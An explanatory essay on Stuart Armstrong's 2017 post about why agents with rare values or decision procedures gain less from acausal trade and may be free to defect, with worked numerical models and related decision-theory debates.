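# Stuart Armstrong on unusual agents in acausal trade

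## Acausal trade and the model behind Armstrong's post

On 16 May 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published *Acausal trade: being unusual* on the discussion forum LessWrong. In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate or affect each other serve each other's goals because each predicts that the other will do the same. Armstrong claims that an agent gains less from such deals, and is under less pressure to honour them, if distant agents would consider its values or its way of making decisions improbable.

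Armstrong's post on unusual agents is the seventh in a series of eight. He opened the series five days earlier by saying that he had never really understood acausal trade, and he wrote it to work the concept out for himself and for anyone else in that position. The post is only a few hundred words long and relies on the earlier ones for its description of the traders and its account of which deals bind them.

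### From a copy of oneself to a stranger

The idea of acausal trade grew out of the prisoner's dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her perfect psychological twin, in separate rooms, who must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way, but neither can influence the other.

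An agent who follows causal decision theory, the view that one should pick the act with the best effects, will defect, because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. But the agent could also notice that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. Then the only possible outcomes are a million dollars each or a thousand each, so she cooperates. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of convergence "superrationality".

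Distance makes no difference to the argument. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, points out that the copy might be in the next room or in the next universe. He reserves the label "fully" acausal for copies in separate universes, which never interact, because copies in neighbouring rooms will interact once they have decided. The 2017 series is about this fully acausal case, in which the agents never meet.

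Agents trade in the proper sense only when they want different things. LessWrong's reference page *Acausal Trade* (2025) gives a simple example. Each of two agents has a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each state of the world is by its own values. One agent's function depends mainly on time and the other's mainly on space. Suppose the first agent is in a universe with a lot of space and little time, and the second is in one with a lot of time and little space. Each can do much more for the other than for itself, so if each uses its surplus to benefit the other, both do better by their own measure, though neither will ever see the result.

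This asks more of the agents than the twin case does. An agent has to judge how likely it is that a partner with the right values exists, and whether that partner would reason its way to the same deal. It might use the partner's source code, a similarity between their minds or a simulation. Otherwise, it can assume that any powerful optimiser would find a beneficial deal. A common objection is that an agent could cheat by accepting the favour and doing nothing in return. The usual reply is that a good predictor would foresee the cheating and give nothing. That reply depends on accurate prediction, but nobody has predicted Armstrong's unusual agent.

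Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Twins cooperate under FDT, as they do under evidential decision theory, which favours the act that would be the best news. FDT adds a view about which correlations should count. Yudkowsky and Soares compare twins to two calculators on different sides of the universe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but their answers must agree if both work. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, and an FDT agent disregards the coincidence. Acausal trade needs subjunctive dependence, which holds over any distance. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map of these dependencies as given, and say that deducing it from evidence is perhaps the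 largest open problem for FDT. Eight years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) described the counterfactuals involved as not yet mathematically well defined. This gap hardly matters for an exact twin, since the puzzle stipulates the link, but someone has to estimate the link to a stranger who has other goals.

### The rooms

Armstrong's model has N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and tries to maximise a utility function uᵢ. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it may accept a loss in uᵢ to raise another agent's uⱼ. A utility function covers the whole world, so what happens in room 1 can matter to an agent in room 2 who never sees it. The agents never interact, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others value.

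Armstrong makes three simplifications. He takes N to be finite, though it may be large. He grants that the real universe is probably infinite, but nobody has a clear way to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of it. He also compares utilities one for one, so a deal is fair when both parties gain the same amount, each by its own measure. Finally, he leaves out any deal agents might have made before they knew whether they would exist.

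The simplest exchange has two fully informed agents that are certain to exist and follow FDT. Each can help the other by giving up some of its own utility, and the more it has already helped, the more it gives up for each further unit. Once an agent has raised its partner's utility by x, raising it by a further small amount reduces the agent's own utility by x times that amount. Raising the partner's utility by x in total therefore reduces the agent's own by ∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2. The same holds for the partner, so if each raises the other's utility by x, each has a net gain of x − x²/2.

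| Each raises the other's utility by | Each receives | Each pays | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best point is x = 1, where an agent loses exactly as much by giving the last unit as it gains by receiving one. Each agent loses 1/2 from giving and gains 1 from receiving, for a net gain of 1/2. The agents still face a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that gave nothing while its partner gave 1 would net 1 instead of 1/2, and the partner would lose 1/2. If both give nothing, both get nothing. Armstrong then makes the partner's existence uncertain, and the gains shrink faster than the probability that the partner exists, an effect he calls the double decrease.

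The outcome depends on the choice of units. Multiplying every value of a utility function by ten leaves the preferences unchanged, so preferences alone cannot determine how much of one agent's utility equals a unit of another's. Armstrong sets this problem aside by treating each uᵢ as a fixed set of numbers. Suppose someone multiplies u₂ by ten and then looks for the best deal that gives both agents equal gains. The first agent now raises the second's utility by about 0.82 old units and receives about 1.21 in return. In the old units, the first agent's net gain is 0.87 and the second's is 0.09, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The even split of 1/2 each comes from a model in which the two agents are mirror images, and it doesn't automatically apply to partners who differ.

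### Deals from before existence

A pre-existence deal is an imagined agreement among all possible agents, made before any of them knows whether it will exist. In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* (2017), Armstrong describes the parties as "waiting souls", one disembodied negotiator for each utility function, who bargain before the universe begins. This resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. If the souls gave every utility equal weight, an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one that was almost certain to exist. Armstrong thinks they would do better to weight each utility by the probability that its agent exists.

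Suppose that exactly one of two possible agents will exist, with even odds, and use the same numbers as above. Under the souls' agreement, whichever agent exists raises the other's utility by 1 and lowers its own by 1/2. Before the universe begins, each utility function has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 1/2, an average gain of 1/4, so the agreement is sensible insurance. But the agent that actually exists loses 1/2 for the sake of an agent that does not exist and will never do anything for it.

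Armstrong compares this with a puzzle Vladimir Nesov devised in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the player for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the player $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the player would hand over the $100 on tails. Being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the player $100. The player learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so cannot make a binding promise beforehand.

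Someone who practises updateless choice pays, because they keep to the policy that looked best before they learned their own situation. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory normally refuse once they know the result, as LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) explains, though they would have committed to paying if asked early enough. LessWrong's companion page on the mugging (2023) reports general agreement that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. Whether a player who made no such commitment should pay is still disputed.

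In that case Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade: universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late*, sides with refusing to pay. His test is whether the agent stands to profit. He starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave an open box holding $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes and usually find the closed one empty. If such an agent saw the problem coming, it would rewrite itself to take one box, because one-boxers end up richer. (Not everyone accepts that this counts against causal decision theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both.) The same motive would lead an agent to prepare for the counterfactual mugging if it thought of the problem in time. Armstrong argues that an agent that first meets the problem after the coin has landed tails has nothing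 to gain by paying, though he grants that there may be arguments from symmetry or from the nature of rationality for paying anyway.

He then replaces the coin with the claim that 17 × 19 = 323. For a second or two the agent doesn't know whether this is true, and it could commit to paying in that time. It seems clear to Armstrong that the agent should check the multiplication instead.

Armstrong writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late." Suppose Omega tells you there was an even chance that you would have been born with radically different values that you consider stupid. Armstrong sees no benefit in serving those values now, and there was no earlier time when you could have benefited by agreeing to serve them.

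Yudkowsky and Soares hold a principle that supports the opposite conclusion. They argue that if it is rational to commit to something beforehand, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. On this view, an agent's lack of a chance to commit is an accident of timing and should not change what it does. One of their main examples is Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller dying in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 in the city. The example supports them less here than it might seem to, because a hitchhiker who pays was rescued for being someone who would pay, so the person who pays is also the one who benefits. In the mugging and in a pre-existence deal, the benefit goes to a possible self or a possible stranger.

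The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant of the mugging, offers a stronger argument for the updateless side. LessWrong's page on the mugging credits it to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the player would also have paid on the other result. Players who pay gain $9,900 every time, while players who consider only the actual result get nothing. Always ignoring what did not happen is therefore a bad rule. This doesn't refute Armstrong's narrower objection, because the players who pay in this variant profit in the actual world.

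Refusing pre-existence deals also doesn't commit Armstrong to giving up acausal trade. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses FDT as a combination of updatelessness and an unorthodox notion of causality, and finds that updatelessness has no effect on the choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent can therefore cooperate with its twin and still refuse the waiting souls' deal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives Armstrong's position some further support. It describes updateless choice as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to, and adds that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, but an agent has no earlier self before it exists. More recently, Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) lets rival hypotheses about the world bargain over a policy, with the choice of an ordinary updating agent as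 the fallback, and picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains. Each hypothesis must then do at least as well as it would under the fallback, which is closer to Armstrong's demand for a profit than the souls' weighted sum is.

Armstrong allows for exceptions. If someone had simulated both agents before they existed, the simulations could have benefited from a deal, and an agent that cannot tell whether it is a simulation may have reason to agree to one. If a large network of agents had committed itself to the pre-existence deal and to enforcing it, complying could benefit an agent. Modal realists, who think that other possible worlds are as real as this one, might care about what happens in worlds where they were never born. They would then have real partners to trade with, which Armstrong counts as ordinary acausal trade. At the end of the series he still called a pre-existence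 deal a possible option, though he could not say why agents would accept a deal that gives them nothing when they accept it, or how they could all start from the same probabilities.

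## Why a rare agent is offered less

Armstrong rejects pre-existence deals, so the agents he considers can trade only once they exist, and each has to guess which others exist. In *Acausal trade: being unusual*, he says that distant agents may know something about the initial conditions of the universe and how often life evolves, and may have run some simulations. They can use this to estimate statistically which agents exist. But Armstrong writes that they "truly know nothing about you", and you know just as little about any one of them.

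Suppose distant agents think there is one chance in a thousand that anyone with your values exists. You know that you exist, but they don't, and you cannot tell them. So they decide how much to do for agents like you based on that estimate, and they would do just as much if you didn't exist.

A distant agent might predict exactly what someone with your values would decide and still doubt that any such person exists, so better prediction doesn't solve this problem.

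A sceptic on LessWrong took the premise further in 2026, arguing that neither agent in an acausal trade would have a description of the other to work from. The sceptic therefore called the usual picture, in which two agents model each other in detail, badly misleading. There are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to predict one by one. If the agents that would reward a particular act make up one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities, others just as rare might respond to the same act by doing harm. Working out which group is larger would take more thought than the deal is worth.

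This objection is serious for deals with a particular stranger. It is weaker against deals with large classes of agents, because an agent can serve a value that many others probably share without modelling any of them individually. That doesn't help an unusual agent much, since few agents share its values or its way of making decisions.

### What an agent can infer from its own existence

Armstrong considers a type, meaning a class of agents with the same values and situation, that is either almost absent from the universe or fairly common. A member of this type can take its own existence as evidence that the type is common. Agents of other types can't, because how common this type is has nothing to do with how common theirs are.

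Some invented numbers show how far apart this can drive the two sides. Say there are a million civilisations, and the type has either one member or a thousand. Outsiders think it 99% likely that there is only one. A member that regards itself as a random draw from the million was a thousand times likelier to turn up if there are a thousand members, so it should now be about 91% confident that its type is common. Outsiders stay at 1%. They can foresee the member's reasoning perfectly well, but it starts from a fact they don't have. (The size of the update depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. A member that counted only the fact that at least one member exists would learn nothing here, because both possibilities guarantee one.)

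Armstrong concludes that members of such a type would trade mostly with one another. This trade may be worth very little. If they all have the same values, each already works for what the others want, so they have nothing to exchange. Treutlein (2023) makes this precise in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is cooperation with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. In a large universe, an agent's gains from ECL depend on the probability it assigns to each other type, given its own type. An agent that is certain everyone shares its type can gain nothing from trade. So a member should expect less from trade as it assigns more probability to its own type and less to types that want something else. Armstrong's exception helps only if the members want different things but share some other trait,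 such as an odd way of making decisions.

Elsewhere in the series, Armstrong adds that an agent that has updated on its own existence can also consider what other agents would infer from theirs. If the partners it would most like to have would conclude that agents like it are rare, it will struggle to trade. An agent that expects all its best partners to predict its existence is in a much better position. Whether an agent is unusual therefore depends partly on which agents are judging, since it could be rare in the universe as a whole and still be what its most useful partners expect to find.

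### The double decrease

Low expectations also affect how much the remaining traders give. To show this, Armstrong returns to the two mirror-image agents of his simplest exchange, where an agent gives up x²/2 of its own utility to raise its partner's by x. He now assumes that each agent exists with probability q.

An agent making the decision knows that it exists, but its partner exists only with probability q. If each agent gives x whenever it exists, each loses x²/2 for certain and expects to receive qx. The expected net gain, qx − x²/2, is largest at x = q. At that point, giving slightly more would lose the agent q per extra unit, which is also the expected value of a unit that arrives with probability q. Each agent therefore loses q²/2 and expects to receive q², for an expected net gain of q²/2.

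| Probability that the partner exists | Each gives | Each pays | Each expects to receive | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter, and dividing it by ten cuts the gain to a hundredth. The gain falls this fast because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. The agents are right to cut back, because if they kept giving a full unit at q = 0.1, each would lose 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1.

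People disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and this could change the value an agent assigns to q. Armstrong says his argument holds despite these disagreements because it concerns what happens when q changes. Treutlein also found a roughly quadratic fall when utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it.

Doubt about whether partners exist lowers q, and so does doubt about how they will behave. They might have the wrong values, fail to agree on terms, or defect, which means serving only their own utility and contributing nothing. Treutlein shows that, with enough agents, doubting whether a type will cooperate is equivalent to believing there are fewer agents of that type. Distant agents can therefore discount an agent that has ordinary values but makes decisions in an unusual way, just as they would one with unusual values.

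In discussion with readers, Armstrong conceded that the effect has a limit. Take three agents who know that all three exist, and suppose that helping one partner doesn't reduce what an agent must give up to help the other. Each agent gives up 1/2 per partner, or 1 in all, and receives 2, so it gains 1. With n + 1 agents, each gains n/2. Removing half of an agent's partners then halves its gain but causes no further loss, because the remaining agents have no reason to give one another less.

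The double decrease comes back if agents can help several partners at once with less effort than helping them one at a time. In the extreme case, a single action lowers an agent's own utility by x²/2 and raises every partner's by x. With n partners, each agent then gains nx − x²/2, which reaches its maximum of n²/2 at x = n. That maximum is 50 with ten partners and 12.5 with five.

Without such savings, the loss comes from doubt about whether each partner exists, so a small network of known partners can be worth more than a large network of possible ones. Ten partners that are certain to exist are worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. If there are a hundred possible partners, each with a 0.1 probability of existing, the expected number that exist is also ten, but they are worth only 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

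### When only one partner is rare

So far, both agents have been equally uncertain. The case that matters most for an unusual agent is when it can be confident of its partner but its partner cannot be confident of it. *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* sets out several rules that cover this case.

Under the simplest of these rules, the utilities of all agents that exist count equally. Each agent raises the other's utility until the utility it gives up per extra unit equals the probability, given its own existence, that the other exists. This probability can differ greatly from the other agent's overall chance of existing. Suppose each of two agents has a 0.1 chance of existing. If the same conditions produce both, so that they always appear together, each can be sure the other exists, and they trade as fully as two agents that are certain to exist. If their existence is independent,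 each gives 0.1. If only one of them can ever exist, neither gives anything.

Armstrong states the rules without working through an unequal pair, so the example here pairs a common agent that certainly exists with a rare one that exists with probability 0.1. Costs are the same as before. The common agent gives 0.1, because that is the chance that the rare agent exists to benefit. The rare agent, if it exists, is certain that the common agent does too, so it gives 1. This costs it 0.5 and it receives 0.1, a net loss of 0.4. The common agent has a cost of 0.005 and a one-in-ten chance of receiving 1, an expected net gain of 0.095.

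The rule has this result because it maximises a total. The rare agent's loss arises only one time in ten, so it averages 0.04, and the common agent's gain of 0.095 still raises the total by 0.055. But a rare agent that does exist bears the whole loss and has no reason to accept. Armstrong describes agents that join a deal only if they gain from it, treating no trade as the default. A rare agent with this policy would refuse, and a common agent that foresaw the refusal would give nothing and forgo its own gain of 0.095. Armstrong notes that such agents make any double decrease worse, since they drop out of deals they would have stayed in if they simply maximised the total.

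The two agents could still agree on a smaller trade. If the common agent gives 0.1, both gain as long as the rare agent gives more than 0.05 and less than about 0.45. If the rare agent gives 0.2, it gains 0.08 and the common agent gains 0.015. By the standard of fairness Armstrong sets at the start of the series, both should gain the same amount. In the best deal that meets this standard, the common agent gives about 0.18 and the rare agent about 0.54, and each gains about 0.037, far less than the 0.5 each would gain if both were certain to exist. The rare agent gives about three times as much as it receives because the common agent has only a one in ten chance of receiving anything.

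Armstrong considers another rule, which multiplies each existing agent's utility by the probability that the agent would exist. The common agent then stops at 0.01, and the rare agent has to keep giving until its marginal cost reaches 10. It would lose 50 and receive almost nothing.

| Terms | Common agent gives | Rare agent gives | Common agent's expected gain | Rare agent's gain if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
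| Existing agents count equally | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | −0.4 |
| Weighted by probability of existence | 0.01 | 10 | 1.00 | −49.99 |
| A smaller deal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| Best deal with equal gains | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The weighting penalises the rare agent twice, because the agent may not exist to benefit and because its utility counts for less even if it does. Armstrong remarks that this improves the position of the agents most likely to exist. The weighting served a purpose in the case of the waiting souls, but it seems to have little purpose once the utilities of non-existent agents count for nothing, since a very improbable agent then hardly affects the expected total anyway.

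The case for weighting is stronger when the probabilities represent how many agents of each type there are. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, whose 1972 theory of bargaining Treutlein adapts, weight each type by its prior probability. One advantage is that splitting a type into two types with identical options and values doesn't change the outcome, because the two together carry the same weight as the original. Treutlein adds that a more probable type would be expected to occupy more universes, which seems a fair reason to give it more weight.

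Harsanyi and Selten instead apply their weights to the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. They use a form of the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of these gains and considers only outcomes that leave no party worse off than it would be without a deal. A low weight can reduce a rare type's share of the gains, but it can't produce anything like the loss of 49.99.

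### Values that are easier to trade with

Rarity is one of several factors that determine what an agent can expect from acausal trade, and Armstrong surveys the others in a separate post in the series. His ideal trade is between an agent that likes staples and one that likes green objects. Both can make green staples, and neither gives up much. A preference for blue objects would be equally compatible with a preference for staples, but it would conflict with the preference for green.

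A rare agent can make up for some of the discount if its values are easy to serve. Suppose the two mirror-image agents each had to give up only a tenth as much to provide the same help. At q = 0.1, each would then give a full unit instead of a tenth of one and expect to gain 0.05 instead of 0.005.

Popular values attract more help because more agents are ready to give something in return, and the double decrease magnifies this advantage. Simple values also have an advantage, because agents that start from different assumptions about the universe will probably all think of them, whereas hardly any may think of a complicated set of preferences. But a value can be simple to describe and still be useless for acausal trade. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants as many nodes as possible in a network where every node knows the name of every other. A distant agent could build another network,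 but it could not connect the two because it would not know the names in the first.

It also matters whether an agent always wants more of what it values. An agent that does is easy to help, since a partner need only make some. For such an agent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a thousand helpers is as good as having one helper for certain. This isn't true for an agent that values only unique, flourishing humans, because a thousand helpers might well create many of the same people. An agent that cares about an average is almost impossible to trade with, because extra copies made far away may do harm by its standards.

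Some agents want opposite things, as when one wants more green in the world and another wants less. Armstrong calls two utilities opposed if each agent would rather its partner did nothing than pursue any mixture of the two utilities. Such an agent may gain nothing from trade except that other agents hold back from pursuing the value it opposes. An agent is also open to extortion if a distant stranger can lower its utility.

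Finally, agents may have different ideas of a fair deal. Those that accept a wide range of terms can belong to the largest trade networks, though Armstrong expects them to gain less from each partner. An unusual agent has more reason than most to be flexible, since it already has few potential partners. In the unequal example above, a rare agent that insisted on receiving as much as it gave could reach only a tiny deal. The common agent would gain only if each gave less than 0.2, and if each gave 0.1, it would gain only 0.005.

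## Why an unusual agent may be free to defect

Distant agents don't expect an unusual agent, so they give it little, and its failure to do its part has little effect on what they give. Armstrong therefore describes such agents in *Acausal trade: being unusual* as "less pressured" to take part in acausal trade.

Armstrong's example is a group of humans who share the same utility function. One of them will become utility dictator and decide how to use humanity's resources. By coincidence, the job goes to someone whose way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's.

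Distant agents don't know that this dictator is unusual. They expect one who reasons like other humans, and they help humanity if such a dictator would cooperate. Their help serves the values this dictator shares with everyone else, whether or not the dictator does anything in return. The dictator can therefore spend all of humanity's resources on those values and still benefit from what the distant agents do. Armstrong concludes that defecting can often be rational. An ordinary dictator couldn't do this, because distant agents who understood how humans usually reason would have foreseen the defection and given no help.

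An unusual decision theory may not be enough to make someone an exception, because people can hold different theories and still reach the same answer. Twins cooperate under both evidential decision theory and FDT, and Treutlein adds some variants of causal decision theory. A clearer exception is someone who follows standard causal decision theory in a community of people who don't. In the earlier paper *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong calls it foolish to cooperate with such a person, who wouldn't return the favour. The dictator in the example receives help anyway because distant agents don't know who is in charge.

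### Before and after the appointment

Armstrong gives no figures, but we can test the argument with invented ones. Suppose each of 1,000 humans is equally likely to become dictator. One is the exception, and the other 999 would cooperate. As in the mirror-image trade, a dictator who cooperates loses 0.5 utility and raises the distant agents' utility by 1. The distant agents raise humanity's utility by q, which here is the probability that humanity cooperates.

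q is 1 if the exception would cooperate too, but 0.999 if the exception would defect, because distant agents allow for the one chance in 1,000 that humanity has such a dictator. An exception who is already in charge therefore saves 0.5 by defecting and loses only 0.001.

The result is different if the exception judges the policy before anyone becomes dictator. A policy of defecting lowers q by 0.001 whoever becomes dictator, since distant agents can't tell one case from another. But it saves 0.5 only if the exception becomes dictator, so the average saving is 0.0005, which leaves a net loss of 0.0005.

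Making the exception rarer doesn't change this. With one exception among a million people, the policy would lose 0.000001 and gain 0.0000005 on average. The loss would still be twice the gain, because humanity receives 1 in the trade for giving up 0.5. Once the exception is in charge, however, defecting is worthwhile as long as the chance of having such a dictator was less than one half.

The table shows what happens if the exception defects. If the exception cooperated, both net gains would be 0.5 in every row.

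| Chance that the exception is in charge | Distant agents give | Net gain once the exception is in charge | Average net gain before the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.4995 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Armstrong's argument therefore works for an agent that reasons from its known position. It fails for an agent that practises updateless choice.

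This assumes that distant agents allow for exceptions at all. If they treat humanity as certain to cooperate, q stays at 1 and an exception loses nothing by defecting, so even an updateless one should defect. But this requires distant agents to neglect rare cases systematically, for example by rounding a very high probability up to certainty, rather than just overlook them by chance. Suppose each distant agent studies 100 random civilisations like ours and gives according to the share that cooperate. About nine in ten will find no exception and give the full amount, but the others will find at least one and give at most 0.99, so the average gift will still be 0.999.

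Armstrong's view of the counterfactual mugging supports reasoning from the position an agent knows it is in. In his post on pre-existence deals, he describes an agent that first hears of the mugging after the coin toss as having "lucked out", and the exceptional dictator is lucky in much the same way.

However, that stance covers only agents that had no earlier chance to commit, and the dictator existed before the appointment. If it thought about the problem then, and recognised a link between its policy and what distant agents would expect, it stood to gain 0.0005 on average by committing to cooperate. That is a thousandth of what the trade is worth to humanity, so it might not have been worth much effort. But by Armstrong's own test, a dictator who saw both the problem and the link in time should have committed.

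A causal decision theorist would have seen no reason to commit, because distant agents never learn of anything the dictator does. Armstrong observes that a causal decision theorist will rewrite itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor makes its prediction after learning of the change.

*Anthropic decision theory* describes a similar conflict between an individual and the group it comes from. In its example, magical brands make all agents with the same brand cooperate with one another. From a causal point of view, an individual has no reason to take a brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want each of them to take every brand available. According to the paper, precommitment could have the same effect in reality. Before the appointment, the human community is in the ancestor's position and would want the exception to commit.

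### Why the community cannot plan to use the loophole

Armstrong points out that a community would defeat its own purpose if it deliberately appointed the exception to get the distant agents' help without giving anything in return, because the appointment would no longer be unlikely. Distant agents who can predict how humans reason can also predict the plan. If the community is certain to appoint the exception, the distant agents give nothing, and humanity loses the 0.5 it would have gained from honest trade.

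A less blatant version also fails. Suppose the community holds a lottery but gives the exception a hundred times as many tickets as anyone else. The exception's chance of winning rises to about 0.09, and humanity's average gain falls from 0.4995 to about 0.45. Every increase in that chance lowers the average, so the community does best by keeping the exception out of office.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If people who make decisions in unusual ways are more likely to seek power, or better at getting it, distant agents who understand human politics well would expect unusual dictators and give less. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on the dictator having gained power by coincidence, because a dictator who rose through its unusual way of deciding is less surprising to those agents than it may think.

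### A dictator with different values

Armstrong says that a dictator whose utility function differs from everyone else's has even more reason to defect than one who shares their values, because it gets almost no benefit from cooperation. Distant agents try to serve the values they expect humans to have, and this dictator doesn't hold those values.

If the dissenter cares nothing for what other humans want, it loses 0.5 by cooperating and gains nothing. The fall in q from 1 to 0.999 doesn't matter to it either. The calculation before the appointment also changes, because a policy of defecting spares the dissenter an average loss of 0.0005 and has no downside for it. Even an updateless dissenter should therefore defect.

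Most real dissenters would share some of their neighbours' values. Suppose the dissenter values each unit of help at a fraction s of its value to other humans. Judged from before the appointment, a policy of defecting loses 0.001 × s and saves 0.0005, so defecting is better whenever s is below one half. An updateless dictator should therefore cooperate if it is unusual only in how it decides, but defect if it is also fairly indifferent to what humanity receives.

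A fully indifferent dissenter would have reason to honour humanity's deal only under a pre-existence agreement, which Armstrong rejects. It might still make a small trade of its own. If distant agents allow for the 1-in-1,000 chance that someone with its values is in charge, they might raise its utility by 0.001. In return, it could raise theirs by up to about 0.045 without losing more than it gains. Giving them the full unit that an ordinary dictator gives would lower its own utility by 0.5.

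Armstrong expects a sensible community to resolve its internal differences before it appoints anyone. If the community agrees on a compromise that includes the dissenter's values, and distant agents expect communities to do this, some of the distant agents' help will benefit the dissenter too. The dissenter then has more to lose by defecting, but once it is in charge, the loss is still tiny compared with the 0.5 it saves.

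### Is the dictator really an exception?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, published in January 2018, Lukas Gloor is more suspicious of people who find reasons to treat their own position as special. MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is an older name for ECL. Nobody can calculate the ideal compromise among all the agents in a large universe, so Gloor suggests that people follow simple rules, such as helping other value systems when the benefit is large and the sacrifice is small. He calls it "superrationalizing" when people think they are following one rule but are actually guided by another.

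Gloor illustrates this with two invented groups of agents. Straightforwardists want things that agents with most other value systems also want, so they decide that a crude rule, such as doing whatever benefits many value systems, is good enough. Complicatedists want things that few others care about. They worry that others will overlook them, so they devote their efforts to a value system even more obscure than their own. Each group assumes that everyone else will follow its rule, but it chose the rule because of a feature that only its own members have. Others will choose differently, and the group won't get the help it expects. Gloor argues that nobody can use such asymmetries to gain an unfair advantage if they cooperate properly, though he adds that proper cooperation may be extremely complicated.

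A dictator who thinks "I may defect, because nobody could have predicted me" is open to the same suspicion. Everyone is unusual in some way, and a person with 0.5 to gain has a strong motive to find the relevant way. If 600 of the 1,000 candidates would each find such an excuse, distant agents would give 0.4, and a dictator who defected would end up with 0.4 instead of the 0.5 available if everyone cooperated. The relevant chance in the table is therefore the chance of having any dictator who would reason like this one, whatever their excuse.

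Gloor's argument doesn't quite apply to Armstrong's dictator. Gloor assumes that the participants make decisions in very similar ways and differ mainly in their circumstances. They can then all use the same general method for choosing a rule, even if that leads each of them to act differently. Armstrong stipulates that the dictator doesn't share this method. Gloor also accepts that small asymmetries can break the link between agents' decisions. His example is someone who commits to an updateless compromise because they expect to be on the winning side, and who therefore can't assume that people without that expectation will commit too. So a genuine exception can defect, but someone who wrongly believes they are an exception will lose by defecting, and it may be hard for either of them to tell which they are.

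A dictator whose decisions have no link with those of other humans may still be linked to agents elsewhere. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, argues that even a world dictator can gain a great deal from ECL. In its example, each agent can spend resources on goods that only it values or on goods that everyone values a little. A dictator with no distant partners would choose its private goods. But if its choice is evidence of what many distant agents choose, it can't expect them to provide the shared goods while it spends resources on its private ones, so it has no incentive to free-ride.

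Even a weak correlation with distant agents can give the dictator reason not to defect. Suppose the dictator values its private goods a thousand times as much as the shared ones, and its decisions have a 1% correlation with those of a million distant agents. If each of those agents counts as a hundredth of a perfectly correlated one, spending a dollar on shared goods is evidence of about 10,000 dollars of such spending elsewhere. To the dictator, that is worth ten times as much as the dollar of private goods it gives up. Armstrong's conclusion therefore holds only if the dictator's decisions are almost unconnected with those of distant agents as well as with those of other humans.

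### If someone is simulating the dictator

In his one sentence on simulations, Armstrong says that things might be different for an agent that thinks it could be in one, but that unusual agents aren't very informative there either. Distant agents who want to know how humanity generally behaves would learn little from a simulation in which an eccentric happened to take charge.

Tom Davidson takes a different view in a 2026 post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. He argues that any simulation of our world would reveal who has power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, what they value and whether they want to trade. The simulation's purpose wouldn't matter, because even people who ran it for entertainment could sell the information to neighbours interested in acausal trade. Anyone who watched Armstrong's dictator in such a simulation would have the information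 that Armstrong's distant agents lack.

The dictator could lose its freedom to defect if some distant agents have watched it specifically and give only if it cooperates, while the rest rely on the general estimate of 0.999. Defecting stops being worthwhile once the observers provide about half of the help. The dictator may also be unable to tell whether it is the original or a simulation, and a simulator can reward it directly. Davidson notes that trade based on simulations can therefore work even with causal decision theorists, who would otherwise be the least likely to cooperate.

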